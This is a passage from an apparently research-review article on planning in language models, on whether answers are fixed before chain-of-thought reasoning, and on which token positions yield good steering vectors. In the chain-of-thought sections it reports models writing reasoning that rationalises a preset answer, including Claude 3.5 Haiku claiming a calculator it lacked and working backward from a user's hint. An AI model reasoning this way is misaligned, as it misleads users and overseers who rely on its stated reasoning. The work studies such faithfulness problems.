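Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even a 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Both tested Qwen-3, so model family does not explain the difference.

Whether a model plans backward depends partly on the definition. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features in the larger models they tested, the middle of the line changed. That is enough for backward planning as Maar and colleagues define it, but Hanna and Ameisen also require the changed words to suit the new rhyme.

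The metrics also differ in sensitivity. The regeneration metric removes the first line, so only the words of the second line can favour a rhyme, and any rate above chance counts as a positive result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model had a strong source for the rhyme regardless of the words in between. If the wording only slightly favoured a rhyme, the first test could detect the effect while the second missed it.

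The two groups also changed different things. Most of the models Maar and colleagues tested responded to steering at the last word in the lower layers. Such steering is close to replacing the word, and may change what the next line is about. Hanna and Ameisen changed features for the vowel and final consonant, which mostly keeps the subject the same. If models choose the middle of a line by subject and its ending by sound, steering at the word would produce lines that suit the new rhyme, and changing the sound features would not. This would explain both results without planning over a whole line, but neither study tested it.

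The two papers disagree less about the choice between "a" and "an" than they seem to. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and their prompts showed one example with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen used harder sentences and a single example, which usually contained "a". Maar and colleagues also measured whether steering changed the choice of article, which can happen even in a model that often chooses wrongly. A one-billion-parameter model could therefore pass their test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

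The best example so far of a planned word shaping the words before it comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's "rabbit" feature, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed to fit the new rhyme word. It remains unclear whether the sound of a rhyme, separate from its meaning, shapes a whole line. One direct test would steer only the sound, then delete the first line and regenerate the ending.

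### Planning and improvising in code

Articles and rhymes are convenient because a researcher knows which later word to look for. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a method for finding planned tokens without choosing them in advance, and applies it to Gemma 2 2B. It uses units from sparse autoencoders and counts a unit as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

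- **Future-token encoding:** the logit lens, applied to the unit's direction, ranks the later token among its top few.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the unit's direction at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

A unit that encodes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears counts as improvisation.

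The chat version of Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No unit met both criteria. Units that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, where they combined with units for the word's sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Jacopin likewise found no effect on the rhyme after intervening on the same model at the newline.

The researchers then took 60 short Python problems that the chat version could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the method was inconclusive on the rest. One problem asks the model to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it does by adding an argument that ends in "[1]". When the model was about to write the comma before that argument, a unit was already promoting "1". When the researchers suppressed the unit, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

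However, suppressing a unit can remove a later token even if the unit didn't encode a plan for it. Once the model closes the bracket, it has no place left for the argument, so the "1" would disappear anyway. In such cases, the evidence of planning depends on the first criterion, which a unit can meet by chance. The researchers found some units that passed both criteria even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

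Another of their examples has a similar problem. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number, and the model uses a formula containing $(n+2)$. The earliest unit they identify as planning for the "2" is in the lowest layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model has apparently not yet read which number it must find, so that unit can hardly represent a plan for the formula, although later units could. The early unit may instead influence how the model writes code in general.

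The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, it had units promoting both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, helps the model choose among plans the base model already has. With so few problems, the gap could also mean that the planning problems were harder.

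### What grows with size

Four of the studies include Qwen-3 models, so abilities can be compared by model size. The table combines Hanna and Ameisen's article and verb results with the patching results from *Where's the Plan?*. In the patching experiments, the researchers replaced one token's states at all layers and measured the share of second lines that took another prompt's rhyme.

| Qwen-3 size | Chooses "an" when correct | Chooses "is" when correct | New rhyme, last word patched | New rhyme, newline patched |
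|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Never | Fails | 1% | 7% |
| 1.7B | Never | Fails | 15% | 2% |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | 42% | 7% |
| 8B | More often | Always | 53% | 2% |
| 14B | Over 80% | Always | 63% | 7% |
| 32B | – | – | 76% | 1% |

The first three abilities grow steadily with model size. Larger Qwen-3 models are better at using a coming word to choose the one before it. Patching the last word also has a larger effect in larger models, but this is weak evidence about planning because it mostly measures whether a model can rhyme with a word it has read. Probes decode the coming rhyme from the newline better in larger models, but the effect of patching the newline stays within the noise at every size, so there is no sign that Qwen-3 uses that information.

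Other model families don't follow the same curve. In Llama 3, last-word patching reached 87% at 3 billion parameters and fell to 75% at 70 billion. In Gemma 3, newline patching worked only at 27 billion parameters, so the ability appeared abruptly.

Comparisons that rely on features are less certain than these because the quality of the auxiliary network varies between models. Jacopin found that the effect of steering differed by more than six orders of magnitude depending on the transcoder. In Qwen-3, the 0.6B model responded more strongly than the 1.7B model on both rhyme groups tested, although the effects were too small to change the text. If the number of planning features rises with model size, the increase may therefore partly reflect better transcoders. The article and verb scores avoid this problem because they require only the model's output.

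Using the same steering multiplier for different models has a similar weakness. When Jacopin repeated the method of Maar and colleagues on three models, steering lowered the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30% but raised that of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points.

Training matters as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that chat versions generally scored higher than base versions on their planning metrics for verse. Hanna and Ameisen found no general advantage for chat versions. Base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at articles and chat versions were much better at verbs, perhaps because the article task resembles pre-training text and the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

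Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns each kind of backward planning separately, starting with the cases that reduce its training loss most. This would explain why a 14B model can prepare for "accountant" but not for a rhyme. The circuits in Gemma 2 9B also fit this account. The two attention heads that move rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, and Maar and colleagues found that a different head was important for that task.

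## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

A rhyme comes only about eight tokens after the line break where a model might prepare for it. But the answer to a question can come thousands of tokens after the prompt, because many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. If the state at the end of the question already encodes the answer, the reasoning may only justify it. Otherwise, the model may be working out the answer as it writes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), who studied arithmetic problems, call the first case Think-to-Talk and the second Talk-to-Think.

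The difference matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check on a model, because a justification written afterwards may leave out what led to the answer. It also matters for planning because, as Maar and colleagues point out, a model that rationalises a suggested answer is planning both forward and backward.

A probe that finds the answer early may be detecting a first guess that the reasoning can still overturn, so it does not show that the model is rationalising. To test whether the answer is already fixed, researchers have to change the reasoning or the state. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little for others.

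### Questions that models can answer at once

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer from its hidden state before it wrote any reasoning. They used five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the colon. They built the probe from the difference between the average state before "yes" answers and the average state before "no" answers, using 500 questions per task, and tested it on another 500. They shuffled whether option A or B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

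The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

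On tasks where reasoning did not help, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly. It did much worse on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models work out the answer as they write. The pattern is less consistent within that task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65% to 90%, but it also had the highest probe score, 0.88.

The probes must be predicting the models' own answers and not just the correct ones, since a probe that tracked only the truth could not score 0.996 when a fifth of the answers are wrong. But neither Cox and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues, who predicted multiple-choice answers before the explanation, had a text-only baseline. A text classifier might do nearly as well by detecting the word "iPhone" in a sentence about the battle of Iwo Jima. Cox and colleagues interpret the probe's direction for anachronisms as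 a general concept that determines the answer in context, rather than a stored "yes" or "no", because the logit lens gave "impossible" among the direction's top words.

They then tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with "...". In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed. They also replaced the reasoning with a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer. This changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% of answers about acceptable actions. The models could therefore answer the anachronism questions without any reasoning, but misleading reasoning usually changed their answers, so an answer that is available early is not necessarily fixed.

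### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the models reasoned, steering towards the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly. As a control, they added random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model on every task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. Random directions changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if strong steering damages the reasoning and leaves the model guessing between two options.

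Some of the steered models invented facts to fit the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him plausible. Others stated true facts and then drew the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that the answer shaped the reasoning in the first case and bypassed it in the second. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as having false facts but a valid conclusion, 40 as having true facts but an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. The last group is more likely to reflect general damage from the steering.

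The experiment is weaker evidence about the final-token state because the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those where the model wrote its answer, but not at the colon. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards certain answer words. The result shows that a direction found at the end of the prompt can control the answer when added at later tokens, but not that the model uses what the colon's state contains. A more direct test would replace the state at the colon alone, as researchers did with the newline in couplets. Maar and colleagues did steer at a single token near the end of a question, but the answers were only a few words long.

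### Working backwards from a hint

The clearest example of reasoning written to fit an answer comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required finding cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, and multiplying the result by 5. In one version, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user claimed to have got 4 by hand, and Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. In the graph, this value depended on the 4 in the user's message and on the multiplication by 5 that Claude had not yet written.

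Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the number in the hint, the reasoning consistently ended at the new number. When they repeated the test with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the hint, though with some second-guessing.

Claude planned backward in the cosine problem, since it chose an intermediate step to reach a goal. But the goal was in the user's message, so the final-token state did not need to store it. The graph also does not show why Claude used the hint, and the researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial.

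Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Probes on hidden states from before the reasoning predicted whether the model would tailor its reasoning to the hint. However, a probe might succeed by detecting that a question is hard for the model, if models follow hints more often when they have no answer of their own.

### Problems that need the steps

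Some problems are too long for a model to solve by the end of the prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tasks, including some that none of the tested models could do without writing out the steps. In the parity task, the model has to say whether a digit such as 2 appears an even or odd number of times in a string of up to 100 digits. In the cycle task, it has to say whether a path connects two points in a graph. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on some of the tasks.

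| Task | Guessing | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 47% | 81% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45% | 97% |
| School maths (GSM8K, as multiple choice) | 20% | 49% | 98% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 79% | 91% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20% | 78% | 82% |

Xu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from single states throughout the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, because the smaller model's reasoning was shorter and more regular. On parity, the probes stayed at chance almost until the end of the reasoning. After the second-to-last digit, they gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. This would be expected if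 the models count as they write, since one more 2 reverses the answer.

On general knowledge and common sense, the probe's accuracy rose sharply within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost every task, these early predictions were correct less often than the model's answers when it had to respond immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain a vague sense of the answer rather than the result of reasoning planned in advance. Part of the gap could also come from the probe, which may extract less information from the state than the model's remaining layers do.

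The early signal is still useful for telling easy questions from hard ones. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the general-knowledge ones but on none of the parity problems, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

They also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from its first few states. This worked on parity, where longer strings take longer to count, but not on the cycle task, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are. A probe can get the length of a string from the prompt, but the model would have to trace a path before a probe could predict its length. This is direct evidence that a length probe can succeed through a shortcut, as the probes of Dong and colleagues may have.

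The number of steps a model can take without writing them down limits what the final-token state can contain. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Yi Xu (2026) measured this number with path-finding problems that a model had to solve in a single pass through its layers. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the models had to discover the intermediate steps. Tiny transformers trained from scratch managed three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Strategies learned on problems of up to five steps also worked on problems of up to eight. The limit has risen with newer models, but a model still couldn't solve a problem with dozens of dependent steps in a single pass unless it could guess or remember the answer.

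### Larger reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split between easy and hard questions in two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. They tried to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning, in three ways:

- a probe on the hidden states;
- forced answering, which stops the reasoning and makes the model choose an option immediately;
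- a monitor, another language model that reads the reasoning so far and infers which option it favours.

On general-knowledge questions from a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how fast the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

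Individual questions give examples of both kinds of reasoning. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% confident in the same option throughout. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and became more confident in it as the model reasoned. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer, so the probe's confident early prediction was not final.

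These results are weak evidence about the final-token state on its own, because the successful probe combined states from all the tokens so far. On DeepSeek-R1's general-knowledge answers, its accuracy averaged 88% over the whole response. A linear probe on one state at a time reached only 32%, slightly above the 28% of a control trained on random labels. The linear probe had to work at every position, so it might have done better if trained only at the end of the prompt, like Cox and colleagues' probes. Still, the answer may be spread over several tokens. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models represent whether each option is correct at the separator after that option.

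Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The probe's average accuracy on general knowledge questions rose from 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 32 billion. In the smallest model, the answer became predictable mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

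### Returning to the original answer

A model that has settled on an answer before reasoning might return to that answer after someone alters its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change, some harmless and some misleading, at fixed points in the written reasoning of several open models. The models usually recovered, and expressing doubt was central to their recovery. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

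The model may recover because it has stored the answer, or because it works the answer out again from the question, which is still in the prompt. Early changes do more harm than later ones, which fits the second explanation better. A model that relies on its written steps has few to work from early in the reasoning, whereas a stored answer would be available from the start.

Cox and colleagues found similar resistance to steering when they repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. On anachronisms, the probe still predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along its direction changed hardly any more answers than random steering did. On the other tasks, the probe was much worse than it was for the chat models. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it writes, although they note that their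 steering method may not suit such models. On the anachronism questions, the early state and the final answer may agree only because both depend on the same question.

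## Building steering vectors from the last prompt token

Cox and colleagues computed their steering vectors from the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model began to reason. Many researchers use this position. If that state contains a plan for the reply, a vector computed from it should steer the reply well, and probably better than a vector from any other position. Several groups have compared positions and found that the last prompt token is sometimes the best and sometimes one of the worst.

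### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model's replies more cheerful. The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest and are otherwise as similar as possible, such as a list of questions preceded by "Answer cheerfully" and the same questions preceded by "Answer gloomily". The researcher runs the model on every prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer $\ell$ and one position, here the last prompt token. The model doesn't have to write a reply. The steering vector is the average state over the $n$ cheerful prompts minus the average over the $m$ gloomy ones:

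$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(p_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_\ell(p_j^{-}).$$

When the model later answers a new prompt, the researcher changes its states at layer $\ell$ to

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell,$$

usually at every token the model generates. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards gloom.

Real states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The table gives invented states for three questions.

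| Question about | Cheerful prompt | Gloomy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Work | (5, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Travel | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |

The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). The second number varies with the question but has the same average in both sets, so it cancels. If a new prompt produces the state (1.5, 4), steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes it to (4.5, 4), and the first number is then well within the range of the cheerful prompts. With $\alpha = 2$ the state becomes (7.5, 4), and the first number is higher than for any cheerful prompt in the table. Later layers then receive a state unlike their normal inputs, which is probably why strong steering damages the text.

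The researcher still has to choose the layer and the strength, usually by trial. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with strengths of −1 and 1. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. They then tested a range of strengths at the best layer and kept to moderate ones because larger values made the generated text worse. On multiple-choice questions about whether the larger model would accept changes to itself, the average probability of the accepting answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. On the same test for flattery, adding the vector meant to increase flattery slightly lowered the probability of the flattering answer.

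Others use a fixed rule. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered three models towards seven character traits and their opposites, always at a layer near the middle and with a strength of 2. On short school exam answers scored from 0 to 1, steering towards a trait at this strength changed the average score of Qwen3-4B by 0.172 but that of Qwen3-32B by only 0.021. Scaling the vector to the typical length of the model's states at that layer can make strengths more comparable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this when they steered models between their usual assistant character and other roles.

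### Principal components and probes

Difference in means is the simplest way to get a direction from the saved states. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it and two alternatives in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, and compute all three from the last prompt token.

One alternative uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The researcher pairs up the prompts, subtracts one state from the other within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. In the example, the differences are (2, −1), (3, 1) and (4, 0). If the analysis includes each difference with both signs, the first component is about (1, 0.04), almost the same direction as (3, 0). But (−1, −0.04) is an equally good answer, so the researcher needs some labelled examples to tell which end is cheerful. The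 largest variation may also come from something other than mood. Lu and colleagues compared this method with a difference in means in three models. At the middle layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical, and they steered equally well. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because the first component may not match the intended property in another model.

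The other alternative is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets of states apart and use its weights as the vector. The resulting vector mostly reflects whatever separates the sets most reliably, which may be a small but consistent difference that contributes little to the gap between their averages.

### Where the last-token convention came from

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, read concepts from the last token by default. Their prompts presented a text and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of happiness is". When the task was to judge how good or bad a described situation was, the hidden state gave high accuracy both at the word for the concept, such as "happiness", and at the last token. However, the last-token result does not require a plan, because the next word the model has to produce is the answer.

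For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues instead collected states from every token of the model's response, reasoning that the model has to engage in the behaviour each time it generates a token. The paper therefore uses both of the methods that researchers now choose between.

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, is the other common reference for the last-token convention, but it uses the hidden state at an answer letter rather than at the last prompt token. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question with an answer letter attached. One version ended with the letter for the desired behaviour, and the other with the letter for its opposite. The model did not have to anticipate its answer because the text already contained it. Later descriptions often shorten the position to "the last token", which is easy to confuse with the token before the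 reply begins.

Researchers give three main reasons for reading a state at the end of the input:

- **It can draw on the whole prompt.** *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reads the last token because attention gives it information from all the previous context.
- **It is where the response begins.** This is the reason Zou and colleagues gave for reading the last token when the prompt asks about a concept.
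- **It is in the same place in every prompt.** In a chat, whatever the state contains because of the formatting token itself is the same in both sets and cancels in the subtraction. The last word of the user's message could be "snakes" in one prompt and "taxes" in another.

None of these reasons requires the model to have planned anything. The first and third also apply to every template token after the user's message, so they don't favour the last one. The second does favour the last token, but a state that produces the first word of the reply may mostly encode that word.

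The token position also varies between models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) computed refusal vectors from the last prompt token in Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5, but from the fifth-to-last token in Qwen3. Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block before the reply, so the last prompt tokens belong to that block. Akar chose the positions after comparing the success rates of several combinations and does not claim they are the best.

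### One template token against another

The largest comparison of template tokens is by Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. For each concept, they asked the model what it thought of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the rest had no such instruction.

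In this model's template, four tokens come between the user's message and the reply. They are a token that opens a header, the word "assistant", a token that closes the header, and a newline. Davarmanesh and colleagues computed vectors from each token in turn, using the same prompts and extraction method. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully.

| Concepts | Header opens | "assistant" | Header closes | Newline (last prompt token) |
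|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Topophiles | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 |

The choice of token could make a concept look impossible to steer. Vectors built from the token that opens the header worked for about three-quarters of the fears and 73% of the moods. Vectors built from the token that closes it, two places later, worked for about a tenth of the fears and 99% of the moods. The last prompt token was not the best choice for any group, although it came close for moods. Davarmanesh and colleagues report a similar trend for difference in means, principal components and two kinds of regression, so the pattern does not depend on their preferred method, which uses a more elaborate procedure to learn the directions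 that separate the two sets.

The newline state may work well for moods and poorly for fears because it has to predict the first word of the reply. A cheerful or gloomy reply often sounds that way from its first word, while a reply from someone afraid of marriage may begin like any other. This would fit a state that mostly encodes the opening of the reply. But it doesn't explain why the token that opens the header works so well for fears, or why "assistant" works so badly for nearly everything except moods. The template fixes the token after each of these, so neither state has to predict anything difficult, yet their results are very different.

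Davarmanesh and colleagues proposed a way to choose the token without testing every one. At each layer, they picked the template token that attended most strongly to the added instruction. This raised the average success rate to 78.2%, from 61.3% for the best single token. Choosing the token whose state changed most when they added the instruction worked less well. When they also weighted each prompt by how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction, they could steer more than 90% of the concepts.

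This suggests that a good position for building a steering vector is one where the model is processing the relevant part of the prompt, and that this position can change from layer to layer. A model has to process an instruction before it can plan to follow it, so the result is consistent with planning. But the result would be the same if the template tokens only collected the content of the instruction for later tokens to use.

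*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that fill in a reply gradually instead of writing it from left to right, notes that previous work had tried several tokens after the instruction and generally found the final one strongest. This need not contradict the table, where the newline's average is low because of fears, topophiles, personas and experts. A study of a single behaviour that resembles the moods could easily find the last tokens best.

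### One token against an average

A researcher can also average the hidden states of many tokens instead of choosing one. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared the two methods on a task where the model is given worked examples in English and then answers a question in another language. They computed a vector for each language by subtracting the states for English question-and-answer texts from the states for the same texts in that language. They then added the vector to the states of prompt tokens, most often those in the English examples, so that the model would process the examples more as if they were in the question's language.

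Llama-3.1-8B solved 61.01% of maths problems in 12 languages without steering. Vectors averaged over all tokens of the texts raised this to 65.87%, but vectors from the last token lowered it to 59.92%. The averaged vectors did better than the last-token vectors in 11 languages and tied with them in Japanese, where no setting had improved on the unsteered model in validation. Random vectors of the same length as the language vectors also did better than the last-token vectors, at 62.43%.

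Kirtane and Huang suggest that information about the language is spread over the whole text, while the last token is sensitive to its position and is often punctuation. This explanation is sensible, but their comparison is weak evidence about the last prompt token in a chat. Their last token came at the end of a series of finished answers, not where the model was about to reply to a request. They also measured accuracy, which a vector can improve without controlling the style or content of the reply.

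Where they added the vector mattered less. Adding it to the English examples gave the highest average, 64.78%, and adding it only at the boundary between the examples and the question gave the lowest, 63.19%. Adding it to the question alone or to the whole prompt gave averages in between.

### Averaging over the reply

Research on character traits has mostly stopped extracting vectors from the prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as flattery or malice. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes their procedure. For each trait, they wrote five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. Combining these with 20 questions gave 200 samples. They averaged the hidden states over every token of the model's replies, and the vector is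 again a difference in means.

Averaging over a 100-token reply gives each token 1% of the weight, so the opening word counts no more than any other. A vector from the last prompt token instead depends entirely on the one state that produces the opening word. Averaging over the reply also matches how researchers use the vector, since they usually add it at reply tokens.

Several papers from 2026 follow this practice. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, with 1,200 replies per role, and kept only the replies that another model judged to express the role. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a similar filter for altruism, keeping a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored less. For models that reason before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after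 the reasoning.

This filter is harder to apply at the last prompt token without generating replies. If a model ignores the instruction to be cheerful, its state at the end of the prompt still goes into the cheerful average unless the researcher checks the reply. But response averaging fails if the model never shows the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write replies when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left them with no positive examples, so they took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. Researchers can still compute a vector from the end of the prompt when a model refuses, but it might represent the coming refusal more than the trait.

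Wu and Henriksson computed all three candidates for each of their seven traits: the last prompt token, an average over the prompt and an average over the response. They used the response average in their experiments, but the reason they give is that it matches their code, not that it steered better. The popularity of response averaging is so far only weak evidence that it is the best method, because the papers that use it don't measure how much the choice of position contributes to their success.

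*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows why such a comparison would need many samples. It computed vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogue and narration. In Apertus-8B, the vectors from different kinds of text all steered the model, though they pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities below 0.5). Their average effects ranged from 12.2 for dialogue to 18.5 for narration, with standard deviations of more than 20. For each kind of test prompt, the vector from the matching kind of text had the largest average effect. If position works the same way, a vector from the reply might steer replies best simply because the states it comes from resemble the states it is added to.

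Gao and colleagues argue that some of the variation in steering between prompts is unavoidable. In their account, a vector for one concept also contains parts of others, which help on some prompts and hinder on others, and the vector alone isn't enough to predict which. If so, extracting the vector from a different position could improve the average result without making steering reliable on every prompt.

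### Adding the vector only at the template tokens

Most of these experiments add the vector throughout the reply, but Akar's thesis includes a test that changes only the states at the end of the prompt. The thesis is mainly about whether text added to a prompt can reproduce the effect of a steering vector, so Akar first had to check what the vector does when it is added only before the reply.

Akar computed a steering vector meant to make a model answer in German. The vector came from pairs of questions and answers in German and English, using the hidden state at the second-to-last token of the answer. Adding it at four layers of Gemma-2-2B, only at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, made the model answer 90% of 30 English prompts in German. Changing the hidden states at these tokens alone can therefore determine the language of a whole reply.

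This is limited evidence for a plan, because a model that has written one German word tends to continue in German without further help from the template tokens. The vector also came from the end of a finished answer, so the experiment shows that the template tokens can carry a preference for German, but not that the model normally stores one there.

Akar also compared one template token with several, using an earlier method that searches for text whose internal states point in the direction of the steering vector. When the search compared states only at the last prompt token, the text it found produced German replies to 40.0% of the 30 prompts, compared with 53.3% when it used all the template tokens. The difference is four replies, too few to show a reliable advantage, but it fits the idea that whatever influences the reply is spread over several tokens.

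### What a plan predicts about position

If a model decides what kind of reply to give and stores that decision at the last prompt token, steering vectors built from that token should work for many kinds of concept, and vectors from earlier template tokens should work no better. The results for Llama-3.1-8B contradict this, since vectors from the last prompt token worked for only 12% of fears, while vectors from a token three places earlier worked for 74.5%. The plan could still be spread over the template tokens. In that case, some template token should work for most concepts, which is what Davarmanesh and colleagues found when they chose the token separately at each layer. But the same pattern would appear if the template tokens only relayed an instruction.

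The success of response averaging is also compatible with a plan. A model could store its plan at the end of the prompt and still represent the trait at every token as it carries the plan out. Vectors built from the response might be cleaner because they average over many more states.

Comparing extraction positions tests for a plan only indirectly, because it measures how useful a direction is after it has been amplified and added elsewhere. A more direct test would be to extract the vector at one token, add it only at that token, and measure a property that the first few words of the reply do not reveal. The rhyme experiments did this at the newline, and the intervention had an effect in few models.

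## What a steering vector from the last prompt token carries

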